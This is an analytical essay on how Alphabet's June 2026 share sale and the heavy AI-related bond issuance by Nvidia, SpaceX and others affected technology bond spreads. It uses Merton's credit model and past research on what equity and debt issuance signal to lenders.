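Alphabet planned $180 billion to $190 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $31 billion in 2022. Its previous range for 2026, which it raised in April, was $175 billion to $185 billion, according to *Alphabet Plans to Raise $80 Billion in Stock Sale to Fund* (Moran, 2026).

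| Measure | Amount | $44.75bn as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | $180bn–$190bn | 24–25% |
| Operating cash flow, year to March 2026 | $174bn | 26% |
| Cash and marketable securities, end of March | $127bn | 35% |
| Debt, including bonds sold since March | just over $100bn | about 45% |

The immediate money therefore covers just under three months of spending at the 2026 rate, or a little over three with the banks' extra purchases. Fees, expenses and the capped calls reduce the $44.75 billion to about $43.5 billion, which hardly changes the estimate.

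Alphabet's 2026 spending plan alone doesn't explain a raise of this size. If the company again generated $174 billion in operating cash flow, that would be only $6 billion to $16 billion less than its planned capital spending. The share sale immediately raised almost three times the larger shortfall. Alphabet has other uses for cash, including dividends, acquisitions and the employee taxes. American accounting rules leave those taxes out of operating cash flow when a company holds back shares to pay them.

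Alphabet's plans for 2027 explain it better. In the June 1 release, the company repeated a warning from its first-quarter results that capital spending would "significantly increase" in 2027, but gave no figure. A 24% increase from the midpoint of the 2026 range would add about $45 billion to that year's spending, as much as the share sale raised at once. Operating cash flow would probably also grow and pay for some of the increase.

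Alphabet said it needed to spend more because customers wanted more computing capacity than it could supply. In Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said the cloud division had a backlog of $462 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to deliver. The company expected to turn just over half of that into revenue within two years, or at least $115 billion a year. Cloud revenue in the first quarter was $20 billion, or $80 billion at an annual rate, so Alphabet needed a lot of new capacity just to meet contracts it had already signed. Ashkenazi called the share sale a "proactive move" to keep the company's finances flexible.

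Alphabet had already disclosed the 2026 range and the warning for 2027 with its April results. The new information on June 1 was how it meant to pay, although some bond investors took the size of the raise as a hint that spending would go even higher.

### What lenders gained

At the end of March, Alphabet had $46 billion more in cash and marketable securities than in debt. The share sale raised that margin to about $90 billion, not counting what the company had spent since March. The roughly $20 billion of bonds it sold after March do not change this figure, because they added equally to cash and debt.

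Lenders were already very well protected, so doubling the margin made them only slightly safer. MarketBeat's dilution estimate implies that Alphabet's shares were worth about $4.4 trillion. With $100 billion of debt, the company could lose 97.80% of its total value before the debt exceeded what was left. An extra $45 billion of equity raises that to 97.82%. Market value is a poor guide to what lenders would recover in a bankruptcy, but even on a more cautious valuation, Alphabet would have little debt for its size.

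Alphabet didn't need to sell shares in June to protect its credit ratings from S&P or Moody's, and the sale gave the agencies little reason to change them. In February S&P confirmed the company's AA+ rating and calculated that net debt could rise by more than $200 billion before a downgrade became likely, according to Fintool. S&P's threshold is net debt equal to one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2, one step lower on its equivalent scale.

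The share sale probably helped lenders more because it could replace new borrowing than because it made default slightly less likely. Many of them were already close to their limits on lending to big technology companies. If Alphabet had raised the $44.75 billion with bonds, its debt would have grown by almost half, to about $145 billion, and investors would have had to absorb nearly as many new Alphabet bonds as the roughly $52 billion they bought between February and May.

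But Alphabet did not promise to borrow less, and it listed further debt among its sources of funding in the same release. Oracle, by contrast, had paired its February share sale with a plan to sell bonds only once that year. Alphabet's existing bonds still lacked the protections that Reuters had reported missing in February, so the company could spend the new cash and still borrow as much as it would have without the share sale. In the prospectus, Alphabet warned shareholders that it might have to suspend share buybacks while it was selling new shares. This was a small reassurance for lenders, since a suspension would keep more cash in the company.

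The pressure on cash was also likely to last. In August, S&P Global Ratings forecast in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that all six companies it counts as hyperscalers would have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Alphabet returned to the bond market that month and borrowed $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026).

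## How far the bonds fell in June 2026

Alphabet's share sale made its lenders slightly safer, but technology bonds lost value that month. The average spread on highly rated US technology bonds rose from 74 basis points at the end of May to 79 in late June, according to 高's *AI基建“吞金”无底洞*, a Chinese retelling of a Bloomberg report.

Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga (2026) record in *Après-moi, le déluge* that technology bonds made up about $767 billion of Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt at the end of June. If the bonds had an average duration of about 7, the wider spread lowered their value by about 0.35%, or roughly $2.7 billion.

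Individual companies' bonds moved very differently. SpaceX's longest bonds lost more than 3% relative to Treasuries within three days of their sale, while Alphabet's long bonds from February apparently still had narrower spreads in late June than when they were sold.

### Alphabet's bonds

Alphabet's bonds weakened after the company announced the share sale on Monday, June 1. According to 高, some people in the market attributed this to worry about how much the company needed to spend on AI. 高 doesn't name a bond or give a figure, and no published account appears to give a spread change for a specific Alphabet bond in those days, so the size of the move is unclear.

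A Bloomberg report of June 26, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), seems to contradict this, because it says spreads on Alphabet's longer February bonds had tightened. The two reports probably measure from different dates. The June 26 report compares how several very large bond issues had traded since they were sold, so its starting point for Alphabet is most likely February, when the company sold 40-year bonds at 95 basis points over Treasuries.

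Suppose that spread had narrowed to 85 by the end of May and then widened to 88 in June. Alphabet's bonds would have weakened after the share sale, but their spread would still be narrower than at issue. If this reading is right, any loss the February buyers took in June was smaller than their earlier gain.

### SpaceX's record listing

SpaceX raised more from shareholders in June than Alphabet did, though early and late reports give different amounts. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026) lists 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion. That was already the largest stock listing in history, according to Saini's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*.

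The banks also had an option to buy another 83,333,333 shares, or 15% more, and they used all of it. When the listing closed on June 15, the company put its proceeds at about $85.7 billion in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Later accounts round this to $86 billion. (Multiplying all the shares by $135 gives $86.25 billion, and SpaceX does not explain the difference of roughly half a billion.)

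After its listing, SpaceX had about $101 billion in cash, four times what it was about to borrow. Based on that balance alone, lenders would have had little reason to worry.

### Nvidia's $25 billion

The chip designer Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company, sold $25 billion of bonds on the day SpaceX's listing closed. It was Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021. Orders came to roughly $85 billion, or 3.4 times the amount on offer, according to *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026).

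Nvidia sold the bonds in seven parts, running from two to 30 years, and planned to use some of the money to refinance older debt. The banks lowered the spread on the longest part by 25 basis points, to 65, as orders came in, according to *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026; the title should say "billion"). The banks didn't hold the usual calls with investors beforehand. Analysts expected Nvidia to generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow in its current financial year, eight times what it was borrowing, so few buyers probably doubted that it would repay them.

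Nvidia's long bonds still lost value. By June 26, spreads on the bonds due in 2046 and 2056 were about 8 basis points wider than at issue, according to Advisor Perspectives. 鲍's *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场*, published a day later, puts the widening at 11 to 12 basis points. The 5.625% bonds due in 2056 have a duration of about 14.4, so their owners had lost between 1.2% and 1.7% relative to Treasuries in under two weeks.

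### SpaceX borrows $25 billion

SpaceX offered bonds on Tuesday, June 23, a day after its shares fell 16%. The $25 billion it raised went first to repaying a bridge loan, short-term bank credit that a company uses until it arranges longer-term funding. The sale therefore added less than $25 billion to SpaceX's debts.

Orders for SpaceX's bonds reached almost $90 billion, then fell to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final price, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). A drop of about 19% is ordinary, and about half the drop in Amazon's orders the previous November. The remaining orders were still 2.9 times what SpaceX sold.

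Investors did, however, charge SpaceX more than similarly rated borrowers. Its ten-year bonds priced at 140 basis points over Treasuries, about 40 more than the average for BBB-rated borrowers. Ten-year bonds from the chipmaker Intel, which has a similar rating, were trading at a spread roughly 50 basis points lower, according to Quartz (2026). An extra 40 basis points on $6 billion of ten-year bonds costs SpaceX $24 million a year.

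Demand was strongest for the five-year bonds and weakest for the 20- and 30-year ones, which also lost the most orders as the price moved against buyers. The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* reported that the banks had cut the spread on the 30-year bonds by about 25 basis points, to 175, a reduction that lasted three days.

Losses relative to Treasuries grew quickly once trading began, reaching about $305 million by late Thursday, June 25, and about $360 million by Friday afternoon. 鲍 puts the losses at around $400 million.

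Converting these sums into a change in spread requires the duration of the whole issue. The amounts and coupons below come from SpaceX (2026), and the durations assume that each bond trades at face value and pays interest twice a year.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Duration | Loss if the spread widens by 10 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0bn | 5.350% | 4.3 | $30m |
| 2033 | $6.0bn | 5.650% | 5.7 | $34m |
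| 2036 | $6.0bn | 5.875% | 7.5 | $45m |
| 2046 | $2.5bn | 6.600% | 11.0 | $28m |
| 2056 | $3.5bn | 6.650% | 12.9 | $45m |
| **Whole issue** | **$25.0bn** | | **7.3** | **$182m** |

A loss of $360 million is 1.44% of $25 billion. Dividing by a duration of 7.3 gives an average widening of about 20 basis points. (A duration of 8 to 9 would give 16 to 18 basis points, but that duration is too high for this issue because three quarters of the money was in bonds of ten years or less.) The lowest and highest loss figures correspond to about 17 and 22 basis points.

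Prices of individual bonds fit this estimate. By Friday, the spread on the ten-year bonds had risen from 140 basis points to more than 160, and the spread on the 30-year bonds from 175 to 201, according to MarketAxess data that 鲍 cites. One large dealer was quoting the 30-year bonds as much as 28 basis points wider than at issue. The 30-year bonds were only 14% of the issue, but their widening of 26 basis points accounts for about $118 million, or roughly 30%, of the total loss.

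These are losses relative to Treasuries, which gained that week. The yield on SpaceX's ten-year bonds rose from about 5.90% to just under 6%, half as much as the spread did. Someone who bought them on Tuesday and sold on Friday lost less than 1% in cash.

#### Did SpaceX's bonds trade like junk?

SpaceX's long bonds had wider spreads on Friday than the average bond rated BB, the best grade of junk. The spreads were 193 basis points on SpaceX's 2046 bonds and 201 on its 2056 bonds, compared with a BB average of 167. The comparison makes SpaceX look worse than it should, because junk bonds seldom run for 20 or 30 years and investors usually want a wider spread for a longer loan to the same company. Spreads on SpaceX's ten-year bonds, which are closer in maturity to most junk bonds, were still slightly below the BB average.

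Oracle is a better match because it has a similar rating and has sold bonds of similar maturity. After the fall, SpaceX's bonds traded more in line with Oracle's, according to Advisor Perspectives. Before it, they had been priced somewhat better than Oracle's.

Traders told Bloomberg that many of the buyers had wanted a quick profit. A fund can order new bonds hoping to sell them at a higher price on the first day. If many funds do this, their selling can push the price down, whatever they think of the company. Hedge funds with short positions may also have pushed prices down. Credit default swaps on SpaceX began trading actively the same week, which gave sceptics another way to bet against the company.

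All of this probably contributed to the losses in the first few days. But it can't explain why SpaceX's longest-dated bonds kept falling into July, when anyone looking for a quick profit should already have sold. Traders also could not recall another recent bond sale whose spreads had widened so sharply, although other large sales must have attracted some of the same funds.

### Technology bonds and the rest of the market

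Donahue and colleagues, fund managers at Janus Henderson, compared technology borrowers with industrial borrowers to separate technology's own trouble from a general market move. In November 2025, BBB bonds in both groups had spreads of around 100 basis points. By the end of June 2026, technology spreads were about 10 basis points wider and industrial spreads about 10 basis points tighter.

Spreads on BBB technology and industrial bonds moved in opposite directions, so the problem was specific to technology. At a duration of 7, the 20-basis-point difference between the moves means BBB technology bonds fell about 1.4% relative to industrial ones.

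The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about June. It covers more than seven months, and most of the gap may have opened before Alphabet sold any shares. It also leaves out the strongest borrowers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because they are all rated above BBB. Oracle is in the BBB group and owes enough to have a large effect on the group's average, so some of the gap probably reflects Oracle's own problems.

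There is less evidence for June alone. Corporate bond spreads as a whole widened modestly during the month, according to Janus Henderson's *Market moves & themes that mattered* (2026), so only part of the 5-basis-point widening in technology spreads was specific to the sector.

The average spread can also rise when an index adds riskier bonds. SpaceX's $25 billion of bonds equals about 3% of the technology bonds in Bloomberg's index. Adding them at a spread of 140 basis points to a group that averages 74 would raise the average by about 2 points, even if no older bond lost value. Indices usually add new bonds at the end of the month, so this probably did not affect the June figure, but it complicates comparisons with July.

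### A small repricing

The table compares the June moves. The losses are relative to Treasuries, and the figure for the technology average assumes a duration of 7.

| Bonds | Earlier spread | Late-June spread | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US technology average | 74 (end of May) | 79 | 0.35% |
| Nvidia, due 2056 | 65 (June 15) | 73–77 | 1.2–1.7% |
| SpaceX, due 2036 | 140 (June 23) | above 160 | 1.5% or more |
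| SpaceX, due 2056 | 175 (June 23) | 201–203 | 3.4–3.6% |
| Alphabet, longer February bonds | up to 95 (February) | lower than at issue | none |

Apart from SpaceX, the repricing was small. Technology spreads widened by an average of 5 basis points in June, compared with 28 for hyperscalers in the autumn of 2025. The June move was also less than half the concession of about 12 basis points that a hyperscaler typically pays on a new bond. A company that borrowed $10 billion at the end of June instead of the end of May would have paid only an extra $5 million a year.

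Investors also kept buying. Nvidia and SpaceX each sought $25 billion from bond sales and had no difficulty raising it. Orders for the two sales peaked at a combined total of about $175 billion, or 3.5 times the amount on offer, a little below the 2026 average of about four times for US high-grade sales.

Demand for hyperscaler bonds fell much further soon afterwards. Orders were nearly five times the amount on offer in February but less than twice the amount on offer in July, according to figures from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, reported in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026).

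### Was the share sale to blame?

Technology spreads rose from 74 basis points just before Alphabet's announcement to 79 nearly four weeks later. That timing is consistent with the announcement having widened them, but a great deal else happened in between.

Above all, companies sold a lot of bonds. US high-grade sales had reached $175 billion by June 23, already a record for June, passing the $169 billion sold in June 2020. Nvidia and SpaceX accounted for 29% of the total. By then, hyperscalers, data center companies and chipmakers had borrowed about $165 billion in 2026, $27 billion more than in all of 2025, according to Neuberger Berman.

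Investors also had a new reason, apart from Alphabet's share sale, to expect more borrowing. In mid-June, JPMorgan raised its five-year forecast for investment-grade bonds to finance data centers from $1.5 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

Nvidia is the most useful case for telling the causes apart. It sold no shares in June, and it had far more cash coming in than it needed to repay its debts. If Alphabet's share sale meant higher AI spending, Nvidia would have received some of the money. The spreads on its long bonds still widened by 8 to 12 basis points, and the large supply of new bonds explains this widening much better than Alphabet's share sale does.

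The best evidence that the share sale hurt bonds is that Alphabet's own bonds began to weaken before Nvidia or SpaceX had borrowed anything. But a fall in their price would partly reflect the jump in Treasury yields on June 5, and nobody can subtract that effect without a published spread. The share sale probably did some harm to Alphabet's bonds for a time, but I think it caused only a small part of the rise in the technology average.

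However, bond supply and the share sale partly overlap as explanations. If investors took the sale as a sign that Alphabet would spend more, they would also have expected it to borrow more and could have asked for a wider spread before any new bonds appeared. Daily spreads would help to test this. A rise concentrated in the first week of June would point to Alphabet's announcement, and one that began around June 15 would point to the bond sales.

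## Why a share sale can hurt bondholders: Tom Murphy's reading and the replies

Whether new equity helps lenders depends on what the company does next. 高 reported that Tom Murphy, head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, took the June share sales as a sign that the companies' capital spending would probably keep rising. More spending can bring more debt and a riskier business, which can hurt lenders more than the new equity helps them.

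### A loan with a put option inside it

The standard way to work out what equity does for lenders comes from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. Imagine a company whose only debt is a single payment due on a single date. On that date the shareholders can pay the debt and keep the company, or refuse and leave the company to its lenders. They will pay only if the assets are worth more than the debt. The lenders therefore receive

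debt due − max(0, debt due − value of the assets)

The second term is the payoff of a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the shareholders have the right to sell the company to its lenders for the amount of the debt. *Essays on Corporate Bond Markets* (Chen, 2014) treats a corporate bond as a default-free loan minus a put option on the company's assets. Lenders charge the spread in exchange for granting this option.

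If *A* is the value of the assets today, *D* the debt due in *T* years, *r* the government bond yield and *σ* the volatility of the assets, then

put = D·e^(−rT)·N(−d₂) − A·N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(A/D) + (r + σ²/2)·T] ÷ (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

spread = −ln(1 − put ÷ D·e^(−rT)) ÷ T

N is the cumulative normal distribution. Volatility measures how widely the assets' value swings from year to year. The put is worth more, and the spread is wider, when the company has fewer assets, more debt or more volatile assets.

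### An invented company in three steps

Suppose a company's business is worth $100 billion and has a volatility of 25%. The company owes $50 billion in five years, and government bonds yield 4%. If repayment were certain, the debt would be worth $40.9 billion today. The put is worth $0.8 billion, so the debt is worth $40.1 billion, which implies a spread of 40 basis points over government bonds.

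The company now sells $10 billion of new shares and puts the money into five-year Treasuries. These will have grown to $12.2 billion when the debt falls due, so repaying only the other $37.8 billion depends on the business. The spread drops to 10 basis points. Shareholders paid in $10 billion, but their stake rose by only $9.4 billion because the other $0.6 billion went to the lenders.

The company then borrows $11.8 billion from new lenders, promising to repay $15 billion in five years on equal terms with the old lenders. It sells the Treasuries and spends all the money on projects that raise the volatility of the whole company to 28%.

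| | Starting company | After selling shares and keeping the cash | After borrowing and investing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100bn | $110bn | $121.8bn |
| Debt due in five years | $50bn | $50bn | $65bn |
| Volatility | 25% | 25%, and none on the cash | 28% |
| Value of the put | $0.8bn | $0.2bn | $2.1bn |
| Spread | 40 bp | 10 bp | 81 bp |
| Value of the original debt | $40.1bn | $40.7bn | $39.3bn |

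The original lenders end up 2% worse off than if the company had not sold shares. Borrowing alone would have widened the spread to 51 basis points, and the riskier projects add the other 30.

A company can raise more from shareholders than from lenders and still leave its old lenders no safer. If it puts the $10 billion from shareholders into more of its existing business, and volatility stays at 25%, borrowing another $6.7 billion brings the spread back to 40 basis points.

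The third step has to be added to Merton's model, because the model assumes that the company will not borrow again before the debt falls due. Alphabet's lenders had no assurance of this.

### What Murphy inferred

高 reported that many bond investors thought companies with strong operating cash flow would not rush to raise so much money unless AI spending was going to far exceed earlier expectations. These investors reasoned that more debt would then follow. Murphy mentioned only the spending.

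The inference rests on the fact that a company's cash has to add up. Leaving out acquisitions and other smaller items:

operating cash flow + new shares + new borrowing = capital spending + payouts to shareholders + increase in cash

When a company unexpectedly sells $45 billion of shares, at least one other part of its finances has to change. Murphy expected it to be capital spending. Borrowing could also fall, as a hopeful bondholder would assume, or the company might hold more cash for a while.

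Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs favours something close to that last reading. In *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), she describes the hyperscalers' bond sales as a way of getting ahead of a multi-year investment cycle. On that view, a large fundraising may only pay in advance for plans investors already know about.

Older research gives Murphy some support. *Understanding Stock Price Behavior around the Time of Equity Issues* found that companies' debt ratios did not rise before they sold shares, so they probably weren't selling mainly because they lacked borrowing capacity. Tobin's q, the market value of a company relative to the cost of replacing its assets, followed a pattern consistent with raising money for new investment. That fits Alphabet, which had no trouble borrowing in May.

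The argument fits SpaceX less well, because it did not have cash flow to spare. According to 高, S&P expected SpaceX to use up about $113 billion by the end of 2027 and another $90 billion in 2028, together roughly twice the cash it held after its listing. Investors already knew before the share sale that SpaceX planned to spend a lot.

Murphy was right about the direction of Alphabet's spending plans. By the end of October, Alphabet's forecast for 2026 capital spending had reached $195 billion to $205 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026), up from $180 billion to $190 billion at the time of the share sale. But spending forecasts had been rising all year, so a further rise was a fairly safe prediction with or without the share sale.

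### Woodside: equity on top of debt

Higher spending hurts lenders mainly if the company borrows to pay for it. Anthony Woodside, head of multi-sector fixed income at L&G Asset Management America, said bondholders tend to welcome a share sale because they expect the company's finances to deteriorate more slowly. But he thought the sales meant more debt was coming too, since the companies were using equity to supplement their borrowing, not replace it.

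JPMorgan's forecast of how companies will pay for AI supports him. The bank expects $5.5 trillion of spending over five years. Donahue and colleagues report that it expects about a fifth of this to come from the companies' own cash flow and around $2.1 trillion from investment-grade bonds, more than five times the roughly $400 billion it expects from new equity.

Between November and June, JPMorgan raised its estimate of total spending by about $400 billion and its estimate of investment-grade bonds by $600 billion. Lenders could therefore expect more bonds not only to pay for the extra spending, but also to replace at least $200 billion or so of other funding.

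Lynam similarly says the companies are drawing on debt, equity and their own cash flow together, almost to the limit of what each can provide. A successful share sale gives such a company little reason to borrow less.

Alphabet did borrow again, with a $25 billion bond sale in August and a new euro bond sale in November. That fits Woodside's prediction, but it doesn't prove that the share sale replaced no debt, because Alphabet might otherwise have borrowed even more, perhaps $70 billion in August. Nobody outside the company knows how much it would have borrowed.

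### Narayanan: a good sign for lenders

Arvind Narayanan, co-head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager Vanguard, by contrast, called the technology companies' share sales very positive for bond investors. He argued that managers' willingness to dilute their shareholders showed they had enough confidence in their AI plans.

Narayanan was optimistic in June even though he already knew the risk from heavy borrowing. In February, Bloomberg's *Vanguard Eyes Non-US Markets to Hedge High-Grade Debt Exposure* (2026) reported his warning that a sudden change in the economy could make it harder for investors to absorb the bond sales they were expecting.

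There is also a good argument for his conclusion that doesn't depend on managers' confidence. If a company is going to build the data centers anyway, lenders are better off when shareholders pay for part of them. Without the $10 billion of new equity in the third step of the example, the company would have to borrow the full $21.8 billion for the same projects, and its lenders would be much worse off. The share sale hurts lenders only to the extent that it makes the projects larger or reveals that they will be larger.

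Oracle's lenders evidently thought along these lines in February, although they also had a limit on borrowing to reassure them.

The argument from confidence is weaker because bondholders don't share in the gains if the managers turn out to be right. Confidence also leads managers to spend more, so a lender might reasonably prefer managers who have some doubts and keep the cash.

### What managers reveal when they raise money

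In 1984, Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave the best-known explanation of what outsiders can learn from a company's decision to sell shares. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. If its managers believe the shares are worth $120, every new share they sell gives the buyer $20 at the existing owners' expense, so they would rather borrow. If they believe the shares are worth $80, selling them benefits the existing owners. Investors know this, so they mark the shares down when a company announces a sale.

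The theory fits how share prices usually react. Chen cites a survey of past research that found they fell 3% on average around such announcements. Alphabet's 2.7% drop before the market opened on June 2 was therefore fairly typical.

Bondholders should also lose something if the company is worth less than they thought, because the put becomes more valuable. But the theory is about the company's value and has no direct bearing on its spending plans. Alphabet's managers could have sold shares near a record price simply because the price was good, and an investor who believed that would have no reason to raise a capital spending forecast.

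It also shows when Narayanan's argument holds. Dilution costs existing owners money only if the new shares sell for no more than they are worth. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own large stakes in Alphabet and would bear part of that cost, which makes their decision to sell new shares somewhat more reassuring. If they thought the shares were overpriced, lenders would learn very little about AI from the sale.

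In 1985, Merton Miller and Kevin Rock focused instead on cash flow. In their model, as Chen summarizes it, investors take any decision to raise outside money as a sign that the company's current cash flow is lower than they expected. If they already know how much the company will invest and pay out, an unexpected share sale must be covering a shortfall in earnings, so both its shares and its bonds should fall.

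*The Long-Term Consequences of Debt Issuance* (Lesseig, 1999) describes evidence for this. Robert Hansen and Claire Crutchley found in 1990 that companies' earnings declined in the year they announced a sale of securities, and declined more when the sale was larger.

Murphy used the same sum to infer Alphabet's spending plan. Miller and Rock assume that investors know the spending plan and have to guess the cash flow. Murphy's reading suits Alphabet better, because in June 2026 investors had just seen its first-quarter accounts, with $46 billion of operating cash flow, but had to guess its future spending. The two readings have much the same consequence for lenders, because either way the company has less cash left over than they had assumed.

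How a company plans to use the money also matters. *Signaling and proceeds usage for seasoned equity offerings* (Hull, Kwak and Walker, 2009) found that share prices reacted more mildly when companies used the proceeds to reduce debt. (A seasoned equity offering is a share sale by a company already on the stock market.) Alphabet earmarked none of its June money for paying down debt.

### How bonds reacted to earlier share sales

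Studies of bond prices disagree about whether lenders gain from a share sale. *Firm value and seasoned equity issues* (Kalay and Shimrat, 1987) considered three explanations for price changes: pressure from the new supply of shares, a transfer of wealth between shareholders and lenders, and bad news about the company. Chen reports that the study found bond prices fell. If the sale had only transferred wealth from shareholders to lenders, as in the second step of the example, bond prices would have risen. The fall suggests that bad news outweighed the extra protection for lenders.

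Elliott, Prevost and Rao (2009), in *The announcement impact of seasoned equity offerings on bondholder wealth*, found the reverse. Bondholders earned a significant positive return when companies announced share sales, and lower-rated bonds gained more. They concluded that reduced risk from leverage best explained the results. Among offerings between 1980 and 2000, longer-term bonds also gained more than shorter-term ones.

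Poor price data for older bonds may partly explain the disagreement. Many bonds traded rarely, and Chen notes that most earlier studies had to measure reactions over a week or a month, when many other events could also move the price. The later study, by Elliott and colleagues, found that a share sale helps weak borrowers much more than strong ones. Merton's model predicts the same pattern, which strengthens the study's result.

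Their result is less encouraging for Alphabet than it first appears. Alphabet's rating is so high that its bondholders could expect hardly any gain from the new equity, so even a small worry about future borrowing would cause a loss.

Evidence on new bond sales is more consistent, and it bears directly on Woodside's prediction. Chen used trading records to examine 1,356 bond offerings by US companies from 2005 to 2011. The companies' existing bonds lost value on average over the three days around the announcement, and longer-term bonds lost more. Chen and Stock (2018) extended the period to 2017 and again found losses, which were greater when the new bonds matured before the old ones. In those cases, contract terms that limited further borrowing reduced the losses.

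One of Chen's results is especially relevant to AI. Existing bonds fell more when a company planned to spend the borrowed money on expansion than when it planned to buy back shares. Merton's model alone predicts the opposite, because a buyback adds debt without adding assets, while expansion adds assets that lenders can claim. Chen interprets this as evidence that the announcement also gives lenders information. They seem to have found the expansion plans of ordinary companies discouraging well before the AI boom.

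These are all averages over companies much smaller than Alphabet, so they can't show how much its bonds should have moved. But they make the June reaction less strange, because a lender who thought a share sale to fund expansion would lead to bond sales for the same purpose had good historical reasons to expect a loss.

### How much was news on June 1?

Alphabet had warned investors in April that its spending would rise in 2027. Four weeks before the share sale, FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026) argued that even the richest companies now had to borrow to keep building while maintaining their dividends and buybacks.

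The April warning, however, contained no figure. When Alphabet raised $44.75 billion at once, despite already holding $127 billion of cash and securities, it gave investors a rough idea of the scale of its plans. That was new information, even if Alphabet never said its plans had grown.

The sale was bad news for lenders only if investors raised their estimate of Alphabet's future spending by more than the shares brought in. Suppose an investor had expected Alphabet to borrow the $44.75 billion and now expected it to spend $30 billion more. Expected borrowing would fall by $14.75 billion, and the bonds should gain. If the investor instead expected $60 billion more spending, expected borrowing would rise by $15.25 billion.

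Investors could spread that revision over several years. Over five years, $44.75 billion is about $9 billion a year, or 5% of the 2026 plan. If Alphabet also completed the $40 billion at-the-market program, the threshold would be about $17 billion a year, or 9%. An investor unsure whether Alphabet would spend $200 billion or $300 billion a year by the end of the decade could easily have changed an estimate by that much.

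The 2026 forecast rose by $15 billion between June and October. If Alphabet spent that much extra every year for five years, the total would be $75 billion, more than the shares raised immediately but less than the full program would raise. Woodside and Narayanan could both claim some support from that.

The sale was therefore bad news for lenders only if they revised their spending forecasts considerably, and most probably did not do so in a single week. This fits the modest repricing in June.

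### Default risk or the expected supply of bonds?

Even a large revision would barely change the risk that Alphabet defaults, according to a rough estimate from Merton's model. Suppose Alphabet is worth $4.5 trillion in total, roughly its market value plus its debt in June. Suppose also that the debt is worth $100 billion today and falls due in ten years, the government yield is 4.5%, and volatility is 30%. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions, and where debt rises, the borrowed money adds to the assets.

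| Assumption | Spread in Merton's model |
|---|---|
| Debt of $100bn, volatility of 30% | 0.04 bp |
| Total value half as large | 0.6 bp |
| Debt of $300bn | 1.8 bp |
| Debt of $300bn, volatility of 35% | 8 bp |

In the first row, the put on all of Alphabet's debt is worth about $4 million, so selling $45 billion of shares can't help lenders by more than that. Tripling the debt adds less than 2 basis points, while the average technology bond added 5 in June. Default risk becomes a plausible explanation only in the last row, where Alphabet borrows another $200 billion and the whole company becomes riskier. A few pessimists may have expected that, but a share sale wouldn't normally be a reason to start expecting it.

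The first row accounts for almost none of the spread of 27 to 95 basis points on Alphabet's dollar bonds in February. The share sale could affect the rest of the spread without changing the chance of default.

MSCI found that the share prices and spreads of almost all the big technology companies began to move strongly in opposite directions in July. Merton's model predicts such a link, because a lower share price means fewer assets behind the debt, but the link is normally strong only for risky borrowers. MSCI suggests that investors were watching everything connected with AI more closely, which could make shares and bonds react to the same news even when default remained very unlikely.

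Expected supply is a better explanation for June. An investor who thinks Alphabet will sell many more bonds next year, at a spread 10 basis points wider, would expect to lose about 0.7% on a bond with a duration of 7. That investor has no reason to wait for the new bonds before demanding a lower price to buy existing ones.

The previous autumn, Liddle, Lu and colleagues at Murphy's firm wrote in *Bond investors join the AI infrastructure boom* that technology companies' growing share of the corporate bond market was raising both concentration and risk premiums. They also warned that further borrowing could run into limits on how much of an index one company may make up. Given what his colleagues had written, Murphy very probably had the supply of bonds in mind when he talked about capital spending.

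The long maturities of the new bonds add to the pressure. Vanguard notes that hyperscalers have sold many bonds of 30 years or more, which increases the duration of broad bond funds. At a 5% yield, a 30-year bond has about twice the duration of a nine-year one, so $1 billion of it carries about as much interest-rate and spread risk as $2 billion of the shorter bond. The dollar amount borrowed therefore understates the risk the companies were asking the market to absorb.

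Investors also had a lot of actual borrowing to react to. *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026) reports that US investment-grade bond sales in June were running 60% above the previous year's. Alphabet's share sale mattered to the extent that it raised forecasts of further borrowing, which makes Murphy's inference consistent with the supply explanation.

Heavy supply also explains how investors could keep buying while prices fell. Jeff Schrom, a credit strategist at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told reporters that the hyperscalers could sell huge amounts of debt as long as they paid wider and wider spreads.

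## What credit investors feared about spending and debt

In the summer of 2026, many credit investors feared that the strongest hyperscalers' bonds would keep losing value, because more supply was coming or because the companies might look much weaker in ten years. A wider spread immediately reduces the value of a company's existing bonds, even if it adds little to the expenses of a company as rich as Alphabet. Few investors expected the strongest hyperscalers to default, but they had more ordinary doubts about repayment by SpaceX and Oracle.

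### More bonds than buyers want

In June, JPMorgan forecast $5.5 trillion of AI and data center spending. It expected $4.1 trillion of that to come from debt of all kinds, including $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds (Estrada, 2026, *What bubble?*).

The bank had raised its forecast for debt partly because lenders were financing a larger share of each project's cost. Loans averaged over 85% of that cost and sometimes exceeded 90%.

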